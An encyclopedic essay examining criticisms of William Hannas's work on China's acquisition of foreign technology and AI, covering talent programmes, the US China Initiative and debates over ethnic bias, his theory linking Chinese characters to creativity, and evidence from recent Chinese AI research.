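# Criticisms of William Hannas on Chinese technology acquisition and AI research

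## What Hannas argues about technology transfer and AI

William C. Hannas is an American linguist and former intelligence officer who studies how China acquires foreign science and technology. He is lead analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation founded at Georgetown University in 2019. He mainly argues that China built much of its technology through an organised, state-backed system for collecting knowledge abroad, and that most of this collection involves no spying. Since joining CSET, he has applied this argument to artificial intelligence (AI) and has also argued that Chinese scientists are pursuing several routes to machines with general, human-level ability.

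Congress has called Hannas as a witness more than once. Critics of Hannas, and of the wider approach to China that he represents, say he makes lawful exchange and scientists of Chinese descent look like threats. They also question whether China depends on foreign ideas as heavily as he says, and whether published plans and papers can show how far its AI research has come.

### Career and books

According to CSET, Hannas began his career on submarines and as a cryptanalyst, and earned a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania. He then taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown while monitoring Asian-language publications for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and later joined the agency's Senior Intelligence Service. He specialized there in open-source intelligence, the analysis of published material such as papers, plans, funding notices and news,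 and has used this approach ever since.

In *Innovation in the Crosshairs*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Hannas (2025) said his interest in Chinese technology had two sources. The first was a graduate thesis on what he takes to be a Chinese disposition to holistic thought. He believes this disposition helped China in practical matters but held it back in basic science. The second was his discovery that China treats collecting foreign technology as an academic discipline, with its own degrees, journals and manuals.

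Hannas's thesis topic led fairly directly to *The Writing on the Wall* (2003), in which he argued that Asian writing systems curb creativity. The discovery led to his two books on technology. He wrote *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013) with James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese cyber and military affairs, and Anna Puglisi, then a US government analyst. It gave the first full account of China's system for acquiring foreign technology. He edited *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2021) with Didi Kirsten Tatlow, a fellow of the German Council on Foreign Relations. It has more than a dozen other contributors and extends the account to Europe, Japan and South Korea.

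### The transfer argument

Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge from one country or organisation to another, by purchase, study, hiring, collaboration, reading public sources or theft. Hannas's argument is mostly about methods other than theft.

In *Chinese Technology Transfer*, the opening chapter of the 2021 book, Hannas and his regular co-author, the CSET analyst Huey-Meei Chang, begin their argument in the mid-nineteenth century. China had lost a series of wars to industrial powers and needed their weapons but did not want their institutions. The official Zhang Zhidong's formula was Chinese learning as the substance, Western learning for application. China sent its first 120 students to the United States in 1872. Hannas and Chang think the same formula has guided the People's Republic since 1949, and they quote President Xi Jinping telling an association of returned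 students in 2013 that China would train more and better skilled people than the capitalist countries.

Hannas (2023), in *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, outlined how China built its system for acquiring foreign technology. The government set up a procurement system for foreign documents in 1956. Joint research and study abroad expanded after 1978, and from the late 1980s officials began to mobilise networks of scientists of Chinese descent working outside China, whatever their citizenship. A wave of state talent programmes, which pay scientists abroad to return to China or to work there part-time, followed in 1994. National technology transfer centres were added in 2001, the year in which five ministries jointly urged overseas scholars to serve the country by "multiple means". Hannas reads that phrase as permission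 to supply anything useful, wherever they find it.

Espionage is a small part of technology transfer as Hannas describes it. Hannas and Chang (2019), in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, call it a misconception that spying is the main component of Chinese technology transfer, and judge that the main practices behind AI transfers are not illegal. Hannas and his co-authors had already noted in their 2013 book that Chinese officials lay out their projects in policy documents and that the Chinese media discuss them. Munoz, in *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, a 2015 review in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, called the book's title misleading because a large part of the book has nothing to do with espionage. Espionage could still do a large share of the damage, and Hannas and his co-authors also called cyber espionage perhaps the most devastating form of Chinese spying.

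The last step in Hannas's argument is that this harms other countries. Research is expensive partly because so much of it fails, and a country that collects the results afterwards can skip the failures. On this view, the rest of the world pays for the research and China gets the technology free. In 2013, Hannas and his co-authors called this "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", a phrase they borrowed from a director of the US National Security Agency.

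Hannas told senators in 2025 that the effect of China's technology transfer efforts on American technology is "not quantifiable" but obvious from the importance China attaches to them. This is the weakest part of his argument. Governments sometimes spend heavily on schemes that return little, so effort is poor evidence of effect, and when a Chinese firm buys a technology outright, the owner has been paid. Hannas and Chang were more careful in 2019. They knew of no way to measure whether China or the United States gains more from American laboratories in China, and they presumed that both sides benefit when the Chinese government funds research and start-ups on American soil.

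The report and the testimony also differ on how tightly Beijing runs the system. In 2025 Hannas described a "soup-to-nuts" operation under central direction since the 1950s and said it was pure myth that opportunistic individuals carry out the informal part. In 2019 he and Chang wrote that ministries had designed some parts, that most had grown out of ad hoc initiatives, and that much of the network was disorganised and duplicative. They could trace a general order to pursue a class of technology from the State Council, China's cabinet, down to the agendas of associations abroad. But they could not normally use open sources to trace the collection of a particular technology to the office that asked for it. The 2019 account is better supported, and it is still a substantial claim.

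### The channels

Hannas estimates that China's open-source network for science and technology, which gathers foreign knowledge from published material, employs more than 100,000 people. Munoz describes one of the network's manuals, which two government specialists, Hou Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, published in 1991 and sold to the public. They compared what American companies, civilian agencies and armed forces each release, and alerted readers to documents that US agencies might have declassified by mistake. They advised that absolute secrecy is impossible and that a patient collector can often work out the outline of a secret from scraps of public information.

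Foreign companies carry knowledge into China when they open research centres there. Microsoft has run a laboratory in Beijing since 1998 and announced a Shanghai branch in 2018. According to Hannas, alumni of such laboratories call them critical to China's success in AI. In return, the companies gain access to Chinese engineers and the Chinese market. Munoz observes that they increasingly go along with Beijing's wishes out of self-interest.

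Hannas counts more than 900 technology transfer centres, which match foreign and domestic inventions with Chinese firms that can use them. In July 2017, the one in Jiangsu province held a forum on robotics and AI, where academics from Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, Los Angeles, and other research universities discussed what they might transfer.

Professional associations abroad also do some of this matching. Hannas and Chang count about two dozen major ones in the United States, whose members are mostly scientists and engineers of Chinese heritage. Their examples include the North American Chinese Scholars International Exchange Center in McLean, Virginia, which passed two AI-related projects to the Chinese city of Tangshan in 2010 and proposed eight in 2019. They add that the associations differ a good deal in how far they identify with China's interests, and that some are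 only loose guilds.

The state also recruits people directly through talent programmes, the best known of which is the Thousand Talents Plan, begun in 2008. Some programmes bring a scientist to China for a year or more, while others use a "two bases" arrangement, in which the scientist stays abroad and sends information back. Hannas and Chang searched online for Thousand Talents participants in AI fields and stopped at 100. The great majority came from the United States, typically university professors, and some had received money from both the Chinese and US governments, including the US Department of Defense. A search of this kind can show that the programme recruited AI specialists, but not what they passed on or whether any of it was secret.

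Scholars who return for good may set up a company in one of the parks built for returnees' start-ups. Applicants typically need a foreign master's degree or higher and the rights to a marketable technology. Local authorities and ministries publish calls listing the kinds of technology they want. AI ranked eighth on one such list in 2018 and second in 2019.

### Why legality does not settle the matter

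Almost nothing described in the last few paragraphs is plainly illegal. Hannas responds that American participants and officials often confuse "legal" with "in the U.S. interest". A company that shares know-how to win Chinese customers may be making a decision that is good for its shareholders but bad for its country. The law also generally applies to one contract or appointment at a time, whereas Hannas is concerned with all of them together, and with how many involve a government that has a plan.

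Hannas and Chang sort transfers into legal, illegal and extralegal. Their legal category ranges from company takeovers to conferences and enrolment at American universities, so much of ordinary academic life counts as transfer. The illegal category includes hacking, patent infringement and breach of contract. They use "extralegal" for transfers that typically escape outside scrutiny, which makes their legality "unknowable". Hannas told the House subcommittee more bluntly that nobody can determine whether these operations are legal "because no one is looking".

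"Extralegal" therefore describes only what an observer knows about a transfer, which might prove on inspection to be a breach of a confidentiality agreement or just a lecture. That uncertainty is a fair reason to look, and Hannas mostly uses the term that way, but listing an organisation as extralegal does not show that it did anything wrong. This matters because Hannas and Chang also list categories of people engaged in extralegal transfer, including managers of talent programmes, organised alumni of Chinese technical universities and Chinese postdoctoral researchers at US government laboratories. They published this in 2019, during the US Justice Department's China Initiative (2018–2022), a programme against economic espionage linked to China.

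Hannas proposes barring US research grant holders from the talent programmes of designated threat countries and requiring members of China's overseas support associations to register as foreign agents. But he also wants to make it easier for foreign students and researchers to stay in the United States and become citizens, and he told the senators that rebuilding American research is "the only sure way out".

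### What favourable reviewers valued

Munoz called the 2013 book the most thorough and insightful review to date of how China acquires foreign technology. He thought its authors were uniquely qualified, chiefly because they were trained Chinese linguists who relied on Chinese-language sources. Much of the evidence consists of Chinese officials and engineers describing the system to one another, which is harder to dismiss than an American agency's suspicions.

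The book rejects several common beliefs about Chinese spying, including that Chinese intelligence officers prefer agents of Chinese descent. It argues that China would gladly recruit many more people of other backgrounds but had failed to. Munoz's main complaint was that Hannas and his co-authors were too eager to debunk such beliefs. He thought China does supplement standard spycraft with unusual methods, such as drawing on students and visiting scientists.

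Vann, in *China's Insatiable Thirst For Tech*, was even warmer about the 2021 book. He recommended it to policymakers, security professionals and especially business leaders, and singled out the opening chapter for showing that China can innovate with or without foreign models. Vann and Munoz both wrote for security publications, and Munoz's was the journal of the agency where Hannas had made his career. Academic opinion was more mixed. D. Mitch, in the library journal *CHOICE*, recommended the 2021 book but found that its chapters read like intelligence briefs and were often light on analysis. Bachman's review of the 2013 book was openly hostile.

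### The move to AI

CSET's first report, in 2019, was the survey by Hannas and Chang of China's access to foreign AI. Hannas explained in an interview with Kuo, in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that they looked for AI examples in the channels they already knew and found them in every one. This is unsurprising, since there were hundreds of programmes to search and AI was a fashionable field. Hannas then turned to Chinese laboratories' own work. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, a 2021 article by Hannas and Chang in the US defence journal *PRISM*, described a state-backed effort in brain-inspired AI, whose design borrows from how brains work. Many of the Chinese scientists involved expected it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across most mental tasks, and several later CSET reports follow that prospect.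 Hannas and Chang were concerned that the work makes AI safety harder, draws on American research, and exposes how poorly the United States tracks foreign science. They had found no significant reporting outside China on the programme, which had been under way since 2016. Hannas has pressed the last concern hardest. In 2023 he told the House subcommittee that American monitoring of foreign science was "pathetic", and asked for a national centre, preferably outside the intelligence agencies, to monitor it using published sources.

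## Does the argument treat lawful exchange and Chinese-heritage researchers as threats?

Even a legal exchange can count as harmful under Hannas's argument, and so many of the channels he describes involve scientists of Chinese descent that suspicion can easily spread to all of them. Anyone who thinks researchers should normally share their ideas will object that the argument treats much of ordinary scholarly life as a problem.

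Hannas's own work gives the objection some support. In the opening chapter of Hannas and Tatlow's 2021 book, Hannas and Chang describe the professional associations of Chinese-heritage scientists abroad as "ethnic guilds" that respond to Beijing's incentives. They knew of about 60 worldwide in 2013. By 2019 other researchers had counted about 200, and some associations have more than 10,000 members. Hannas and Chang list the members, not only the officers who deal with Chinese ministries, among the people engaged in extralegal transfer, which includes an engineer who joined to find a job or meet other Mandarin speakers.

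### Replies from Hannas and his co-authors

The books themselves contain the closest thing to an answer. Munoz reported that the 2013 book rejects the belief that Chinese intelligence always prefers agents of Chinese descent. In the preface to the 2021 book, Hannas and Tatlow write that none of the contributors "harbors animus toward China". Their complaint is with the Chinese state and the foreigners who help it. Puglisi goes further in her chapter on students. She says xenophobia and ethnic profiling have no place in the United States, and accepts that Beijing's methods expose people of Chinese descent to criticism that may be unjustified.

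There is no reason to doubt any of this, but most of it concerns motive, and the objection is largely about effect. On Hannas's account, a transfer harms the United States even if the person responsible means no harm. So a reader can accept that the associations are not part of any plot and still have a reason to be wary of their members.

Puglisi argues in her chapter that the Chinese state can compel its citizens to hand over information, and concludes that those who come to the United States, "however well-meaning they are personally", are to some extent beholden to the system. That is a reason to distrust all Chinese citizens, whatever their individual intentions. She also writes that Beijing portrays any change in US policy as ethnic profiling, "whether deserved or not". Beijing probably does, but she offers no way to tell which complaints are deserved.

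Hannas's proposals are better evidence than the disclaimers of how he treats Chinese-heritage researchers. His ban on talent programmes for holders of US research grants would apply to people of any ancestry, and the easier routes to citizenship he proposes would help many of the people who worry about profiling. His plan to register members of overseas support associations as foreign agents is harder to defend. Nearly all of those members are of Chinese descent, and they would have to register for membership alone.

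### Securitisation and the diaspora option

Some critics make a similar case against Western policy in general, without mentioning Hannas. In *The Trap of Securitizing Science*, Shih and Wagner (2024) object to securitisation, which means treating a matter such as scientific exchange as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. They accept that some technologies need protection, but argue that security agencies tend to overlook benefits because their mandate is to look for threats, and that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the agencies' judgement. They write that absorbing new knowledge is usually fair game. Wagner's analysis found that papers co-written by American and Chinese scientists are cited more than papers from either country alone.

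Shih and Wagner also report that joint US–Chinese papers have declined since 2018, as have US–European ones, and they blame heavier scrutiny of researchers. This evidence is weak because the pandemic stopped most scientific travel during the same period and could explain the drop in US–European papers at least as easily.

Drawing on evidence from Swedish–Chinese collaborations, Shih and Wagner find that the difficulties typically lie in grey areas of discretion, not in breaches of law. Hannas would agree, and would call the grey area extralegal. But they disagree about the burden of proof. Hannas wants transfers examined because nobody knows whether a given one is harmless, whereas Shih and Wagner want governments to define the real risks first and leave everything else open.

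David Zweig, an emeritus professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, blames both governments. He told Peaple (2024), in *An Interview with David Zweig*, that Beijing had hoped its scientists would come home, but by 1997 only about 3 per cent of self-funded students were doing so. Beijing then adopted what scholars call the diaspora option, in which nationals abroad help their home country without moving back for good. A summary of Zweig's work by the Australian Centre on China in the World dates the Chinese version to 2001. This is evidently the policy of service by "multiple means" that Hannas reads so broadly. Zweig describes it as a list of options that included lecturing, joint research and starting a business. He thinks it became a problem for Americans only once they saw China as a competitor.

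Much of what Zweig says supports Hannas. He calls the part-time programmes the crux of America's problem, because the people in them ran American laboratories and seemed willing to pass on what they knew. In a short article, Zweig says the Communist Party stopped publishing the names of part-time Thousand Talents participants around 2013. He is scathing about Xi's call to make overseas students a focus of United Front work, the party's effort to win help from people outside it, and says Xi "put all of these guys at risk".

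Zweig disagrees with Hannas about the individuals involved. He says that Chinese intelligence and the armed forces do send spies, but that the other academics were basically not spies. He agrees entirely with a 2007 American commission's description of foreign nationals who tried to steal technology. According to the commission, almost none had come for that purpose or acted on a foreign agent's orders. They discovered that they had something people at home wanted, and acted for profit, acclaim or patriotism. Hannas dismisses the opportunistic individual as a myth. The commission was writing about theft and Hannas about mostly lawful activity, but it would be odd if people who stole technology acted on their own while people who gave lectures were following orders.

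Zweig guesses that 30 or 40 per cent of the academics under suspicion did try to hide their Chinese ties. He notes that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of cancer research, did not rewrite its rules on declaring foreign ties until 2018. He would take grants away from people who were drawing money from both governments, make those with two jobs choose one, and guard serious military technology closely.

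### The China Initiative

The argument began to have practical consequences in November 2018, when the US Justice Department announced the China Initiative. The Department of Justice (2020) said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of trade secret cases had some link to China.

Counts of the Initiative's cases vary. *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative* (Ellis 2022), a defence of the programme for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade secret theft and 12 matters involving fraud on universities or grant-making bodies. *Testimony of John C. Yang* (Yang 2026), given for the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, cites a 2021 *MIT Technology Review* dataset in which only 19 of 77 cases included charges under the Economic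 Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. Yang says the vast majority were paperwork cases about research integrity. Ellis's figures do not support that, since 12 is far from a majority of 77, though the two counts may not cover the same cases. Yang also reports, from Justice Department press releases, that almost 90 per cent of defendants were of Asian descent.

Far more people faced consequences outside the courts. According to Zweig, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) gave the NIH a list of 3,000 ethnic-Chinese academics, and the NIH punished about 250 of them in some way. He estimates that at least 150 people lost their jobs or had to quit, while the NIH's figure is 103. Officials plainly treated open exchange as a threat in the case of one academic, who lost a year of research after giving talks in China about work for the US Department of Defense, although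 everything he discussed was already public.

Some of the fear was deliberate. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) quotes Andrew Lelling, then US attorney for Massachusetts and a member of the Initiative's steering committee, on the NIH's letters about talent programmes. Lelling thought it was good that the letters frightened people because "you want a little bit of fear out there". The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022. According to the South China Morning Post's *FBI ‘did not intend negative impact’ of prosecuting Chinese academics*, an FBI official later told a Chinese-American civic group that the bureau had not intended the harm to Asian Americans, which again addresses motive when the complaint was about effect.

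### What the figures can show about bias

Even if 90 per cent of the Initiative's defendants were of Chinese descent, that figure alone would not prove bias. The Initiative was about China, so even a fair prosecutor would have charged mostly people with Chinese ties. Suppose that 1,000 researchers hid Chinese funding and that 850 of them were of Chinese descent. Under fair enforcement, about 85 per cent of defendants would be of Chinese descent. If only 400 of the 1,000 were, the same 85 per cent would be strong evidence of bias. Nobody knows the real number, because people who hide their funding do not report themselves.

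*Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon's chapter in the 2021 book, is the most direct reply by any of Hannas's co-authors to the charge of racial bias. It criticises an early version of *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), a study by the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim of 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. Kim reported that the share of defendants with Chinese heritage had tripled since 2009, to 52 per cent. Mulvenon answered, correctly, that this means little unless one also knows who works on sensitive technology.

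Existing counts of spies don't supply the missing evidence. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, counted 184 China-born people among the spies identified in the United States between 1990 and 2019, or 12.4 per cent of the total, far above the China-born share of the US population. But the number of spies investigators identify depends on where they look, which is itself in dispute.

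However, Mulvenon's point about the workforce does not address Kim's most troubling result. In his 2021 update, which covers 276 defendants up to 2020, Kim found that 11 per cent of defendants with Western names and 26 per cent of those with Asian names were acquitted, had every charge dropped, or were guilty only of offences such as false statements to investigators. This comparison covers only people already charged, so it does not require an estimate of how many offenders there are. If prosecutors had required equally strong evidence against everyone, one would expect cases against the two groups to fail at roughly similar rates.

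Mulvenon suggested that the gap in Kim's earlier data might have an innocent explanation, either that the cases against Asian defendants were weaker or that the evidence was more sensitive. Weaker cases would not rule out bias, since a biased prosecutor would bring weaker cases against one group. Sensitive evidence is a better explanation, and Ellis also says that intelligence agencies are often reluctant to let prosecutors use their strongest evidence. One could test this by comparing Asian and Western defendants accused of stealing for Chinese beneficiaries, but Kim's data isn't broken down that way. Kim cautions that dropped charges do not prove innocence.

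Kim's other findings are easier to explain away. Defendants of Asian descent received average sentences of 23 months, compared with 12 months for those with Western names, but he could not control for the seriousness of the crimes, and the Asian defendants may have stolen more valuable secrets.

Mulvenon argues that nationality, not ethnicity, explains the pattern. He collected 147 indictments and convictions for China-related theft from 2004 to 2019, and found that people from mainland China made up at least half in every year but one. His best evidence is the scarcity of Taiwanese citizens among them, since Taiwanese share a language and ancestry with mainlanders and do a lot of business with them. But he counts naturalised Americans as mainlanders, even though their nationality is American. Kim's update also counts against the theory. About half of his defendants of Chinese descent appeared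 to be US citizens, and 31 per cent of those may have been innocent, compared with 25 per cent of all defendants of Chinese descent. If foreign nationality explained the failed cases, the share should have been lower among citizens. The comparison is rough, because Kim presumed that defendants were citizens unless a document identified them as foreign.

### The defenders' case

Ellis argues that the pattern of prosecutions reflects bias in Beijing and not in Washington. He says China's talent programmes distinguish "foreign" recruits from "overseas" ones, a category that includes the whole diaspora, even US citizens. He compares the Initiative to investigations of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in the 1970s and 1980s, which probably involved more Americans of Irish ancestry because the IRA recruited among them. He also cites two jury convictions as results of the Initiative. Xu Yanjun, a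 Chinese intelligence officer, was convicted of trying to steal fan blade technology from General Electric. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted of false statements and tax offences over his income from a university in Wuhan.

This reasonably explains who ended up in court, but not why cases against Asian defendants collapsed more often or why so many people lost their jobs because of the NIH's inquiries. It also fits poorly with the 2013 book's view that China would like to recruit more people of other backgrounds but has failed to. The *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that China has not failed entirely. Among cases with a known actor and intent, 33 per cent involved non-Chinese actors, usually Americans whom Chinese officials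 had recruited.

### Hannas's connection to the Initiative

Hannas and the Initiative's prosecutors were both concerned about talent programmes, undeclared Chinese affiliations, and the transfer of technology through universities. His colleague Puglisi was the US government's National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia until 2020, when the Initiative was already running. Another colleague, Andrew Spear, who wrote a chapter of the 2021 book, had worked on the US Trade Representative's investigation of Chinese trade practices, and the Justice Department cites that investigation as background to the Initiative.

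None of this shows that Hannas influenced the Initiative. Neither Ellis's defence of it nor Shih and Wagner's criticism mentions him. Kim's data also show that prosecutors began focusing more on Chinese-heritage defendants around 2009, four years before Hannas's book appeared.

### The dispute in 2026

Defenders of the wider approach now usually accept that exchange has value. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls the movement of talent "legitimate and even beneficial" but warns of technology transfer "disguised as collaboration".

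Both sides appeared before Congress on 25 June 2026, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued, much as Hannas does, that academic collaboration and investment serve the same campaign as theft. He put the transfer of wealth and knowledge at about $600 billion a year, while Hannas is more careful and offers no figure.

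Yang objected to policies that replace evidence with suspicion based on ethnicity, though he did not dispute that the threat is real. One of his examples was a December 2025 rule on small-business loans that let foreigners own up to 5 per cent of a borrower but excluded Chinese citizens. The government soon replaced it with a requirement that all owners be US citizens or nationals.

The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, agreed that Congress must distinguish the Chinese government from Chinese Americans. But one witness, Michael Lucci, who runs a group that advises state governments on security, had called on social media for the United States to strip citizenship from 1.5 million people born in a US territory and raised in China. When Khanna called this racist, Lucci pointed to his Chinese wife and children, and Khanna replied that they did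 not excuse it. Hannas's own proposals on citizenship go in the opposite direction from Lucci's.

Yang asked the committee to base its policies on specific evidence of conduct, not on ancestry. Hannas could readily agree to disregard ancestry, but he would find it harder to provide specific evidence, because his extralegal category consists of transfers that nobody has examined.

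## Does China's progress depend on foreign technology?

Closing the channels that Hannas describes would hurt China badly if it cannot invent much for itself, but much less if it can. Hannas has long argued that China could not have developed as it did without cheap access to foreign technology, partly because conditions at home discourage original invention.

The claim that China's progress depends on foreign technology has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that without imported technology, China's progress would have been slower and more expensive. Hardly anyone disputes this, and much the same is true of most countries that industrialised late. The strong form is that China cannot create radically new technology, so it would stall if it had nobody to borrow from. Hannas made a similar claim about all of East Asia in a work on writing systems, ten years before the 2013 book.

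### Alphabets and abstraction

In *The Writing on the Wall*, Hannas tried to explain why East Asia had, in his view, not invented radically new systems, even though its students were among the best in the world at standardised maths and science tests and its companies made some of the most advanced consumer goods. He spent the opening chapters on how Japan, China and South Korea had borrowed technology, then turned to writing as the cause.

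In a chapter called *The Anatomy of Creativity*, Hannas argues that most innovation consists of rearranging familiar pieces or improving existing rules. He considers breakthroughs harder because a scientist has to notice that a problem in one field has the same underlying pattern as something in another. That usually means breaking the problem into smaller pieces than those it was first presented in. Hannas cites computer simulations by Douglas Hofstadter's research group, in which small routines broke up the program's existing structures whenever it got stuck, so that it could try another approach.

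Hannas thinks that learning an alphabet trains children in this kind of analysis. To read "cat", a child must hear three sounds in one continuous noise, then discover that the same sounds in a different order make "act". He explains in another chapter that a Chinese character stands for a whole syllable and usually for a unit of meaning as well. None of its strokes corresponds to any part of the sound, so a child can learn it without dividing the syllable into separate sounds.

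Hannas believes this leaves readers of characters with weaker habits of abstraction, and that East Asian countries therefore import their basic ideas from the West. He thinks learning characters makes the problem worse, because so much rote learning teaches people to put procedure before substance. A reader needs about 4,500 characters for most material, and each has ten to twelve strokes on average.

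He connected this theory to technology transfer in emails to a columnist who wrote *(某) 語言學家稱漢字阻礙創造力發展* (2012) (roughly, "A linguist says Chinese characters hinder creativity"). He wrote that China had built its system for acquiring foreign technology partly because of these cultural constraints. The 2013 book was published months later.

### Problems with the writing theory

The theory resembles the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, which holds that the language people speak shapes how they think. Eakin (2003) reported in *Writing as a Block for Asians*, a New York Times article, that this hypothesis had fallen out of favour by the time the book appeared. One of her examples was the linguist Alfred Bloom, who found in 1981 that Chinese students struggled more than Americans with counterfactual statements, and blamed the Chinese language. Three cognitive psychologists later found serious flaws in his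 tests. Hannas's theory is about writing, so it could be right even if Bloom was wrong, but it requires an equally large leap in reasoning. An alphabet plausibly makes children better at splitting syllables, but it is much harder to believe that this skill makes adults better at physics, when the only connection is that both involve breaking things into parts.

It is also unclear who misses out on this training. Chinese schoolchildren learn pinyin, which spells Mandarin in Roman letters, as well as characters, as Moser (2016) points out in *Backward Thinking about Orientalism and Chinese Characters*. South Korea is an even harder case for Hannas's theory, because Korean has an alphabet whose letters stand for individual sounds and are grouped into syllable blocks. Hannas could reply that people read the blocks as wholes, but Korean children still have to learn which letter stands for which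 sound, which is exactly the exercise that should help under his theory.

Even if East Asia did lag in basic science, its writing systems need not be the reason. J. Marshall Unger, a professor of Japanese, asked Eakin why a script should affect how people think more than "whether they use telephones". China was still fairly poor in 2003, and rich countries with well-funded universities tend to do more basic science whatever script they use. The psychologist Richard Nisbett blamed the weakness of Japanese science partly on respect for elders, which he thought steered money towards mediocre older scientists. *Sapir-Whorf and the Times*, a post on the blog Languagehat, suggested that characters might do harm more simply, by taking so long to learn that fewer people become fully literate, which leaves fewer potential scientists. A reader replied that Taiwan uses more complicated characters than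 the mainland and is one of the most literate places in the world.

Hannas's best evidence is that East Asian scientists who move to the West do highly original work, which he attributes to working in an alphabetic language. But moving also gives them new colleagues, bosses and sources of money. Most of them learned to read in characters as children, which is when he says the disadvantage begins. If a few years in a Western laboratory can overcome that disadvantage, the change in working conditions looks like a better explanation than the change in script.

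Some critics doubted that there was a shortfall to explain. Nathan Sivin, a historian of Chinese science, told Eakin that one Japanese Nobel Prize in ten years was "fantastic compared to Portugal or Norway". He understated the count, since Japanese scientists had won four since 2000. But Japan has many times more people than Portugal or Norway, so the comparison is weaker than he suggested.

The psychologist Steven Pinker said that nobody could show a link between script and creativity without studying all the cultures that write in syllables. Even that might not be enough, because there are very few unrelated scripts to compare, as Sampson (2016) observes in *Typology and the study of writing systems*. He traces full alphabets back to a single adaptation of a Semitic script for writing Greek, and the only scripts in wide use today that are based on words or units of meaning are Chinese characters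 and their adaptations. Comparing alphabets with characters therefore more or less means comparing East Asia with everywhere else, and the two differ in many other ways.

Sampson is less persuasive when he writes that Hannas's predictions "look pretty foolish" after China's economic growth. He cites an international test of fifteen-year-olds in which Shanghai, Hong Kong, Singapore and Japan took the top four places in both reading and science. But high test scores were part of the paradox Hannas started from. As for growth, Hannas said in his 2012 emails that countries can succeed without creativity, because success often goes to early adopters, and that China excels at adopting. This is a fair answer to Sampson, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because Hannas can attribute any Chinese failure to a lack of creativity and any success to skilled borrowing.

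The reviewer for *CHOICE*, however, admired the book and thought Hannas "convincingly argues" that there is a creativity gap between East Asia and the West. Even if the gap exists, characters may not be its cause.

### Is the argument racial?

Jerome Packard, a professor of Chinese linguistics, told Eakin that Hannas might be right but that such statements "sound demeaning". Hannas said he worried that people would take him to mean that Asians lack intellect. He said "nothing could be further from the truth". He told the 2012 columnist that the effect of characters is reversible, and that people who grew up with them do exceptionally well in places that support deeper creativity, such as Western laboratories.

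This is a good reply to the charge of racism in the strict sense, because the theory is about how children learn to read, not their ancestry. It implies that a Chinese child taught with an alphabet would do as well as anyone. Packard's discomfort is harder to answer, because Hannas was still describing the people of several countries as less creative in basic science.

Two writers who do not mention Hannas have argued over a similar charge. In a 2016 essay for ChinaFile, the Stanford historian Tom Mullaney calls modern complaints about the inefficiency of characters "Orientalism 2.0", an old prejudice in technical language, and points to China's success in computing. Moser replies that the fiercest critics of characters were Chinese, including the novelist Lu Xun and Mao Zedong, and that software does not make characters easier to learn. He defends the right to criticise the script, but his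 own complaints concern memory, literacy and schooling, and he does not argue that characters make people less creative.

### How Hannas's position changed

By the time of the 2021 book, Hannas was describing a hybrid system in which China combines foreign technology with its own research. He went further in a 2023 study he led at CSET on Chinese attempts to imitate human thought in machines. According to CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”*, foreign support is important to China's AI programmes but is "not the main driver", and outsiders must evaluate Chinese science "on its own terms".

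The weak form of the claim is consistent with this, because imports can speed up a programme that would have gone ahead without them. The phrase "foreign support" is also vague. If it means money, training and joint projects, a Chinese laboratory could receive very little of it and still take most of its ideas from papers published in America.

The strong form is harder to defend. CSET describes Chinese scholars as working under a mandate to achieve a "first mover advantage" in AGI, and treats their efforts as credible. A country that can only improve on other people's inventions is unlikely to build AGI first. Hannas could say that China is pursuing AGI but can't reach it, but then his warnings about Chinese AI would be much less urgent.

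He does not seem to have given up the older theory altogether, since he told senators in 2025 that holistic thought had held China back in basic science. Perhaps he now regards this way of thinking as a handicap that China can overcome with enough money and organisation. That would be reasonable, but it is very different from saying that China cannot create radically new technology.

### Chips, methods and borrowed answers

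Recent Chinese AI work shows both dependence on foreign technology and originality. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips designed by the American company Nvidia. Another Chinese company, iFlytek, said in January 2025 that it had trained a reasoning model entirely on domestic hardware, so foreign chips were not essential for every purpose, though DeepSeek evidently preferred them. Reliance on foreign chips is also poor evidence about creativity. Nvidia relies on Taiwan, where people read Chinese characters, to make its most advanced chips, but this doesn't show that Americans are bad at abstract thought.

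DeepSeek has also published methods of its own. One of them, multi-head latent attention, compresses the information that a language model has to keep in memory as it works through a text, which makes the model cheaper to run. It modifies the transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most large language models use. American laboratories have also spent most of the years since 2017 improving the transformer, so a believer in the strong form who called DeepSeek's method uncreative because it improves on a Western idea would have to say the same of those laboratories' work.

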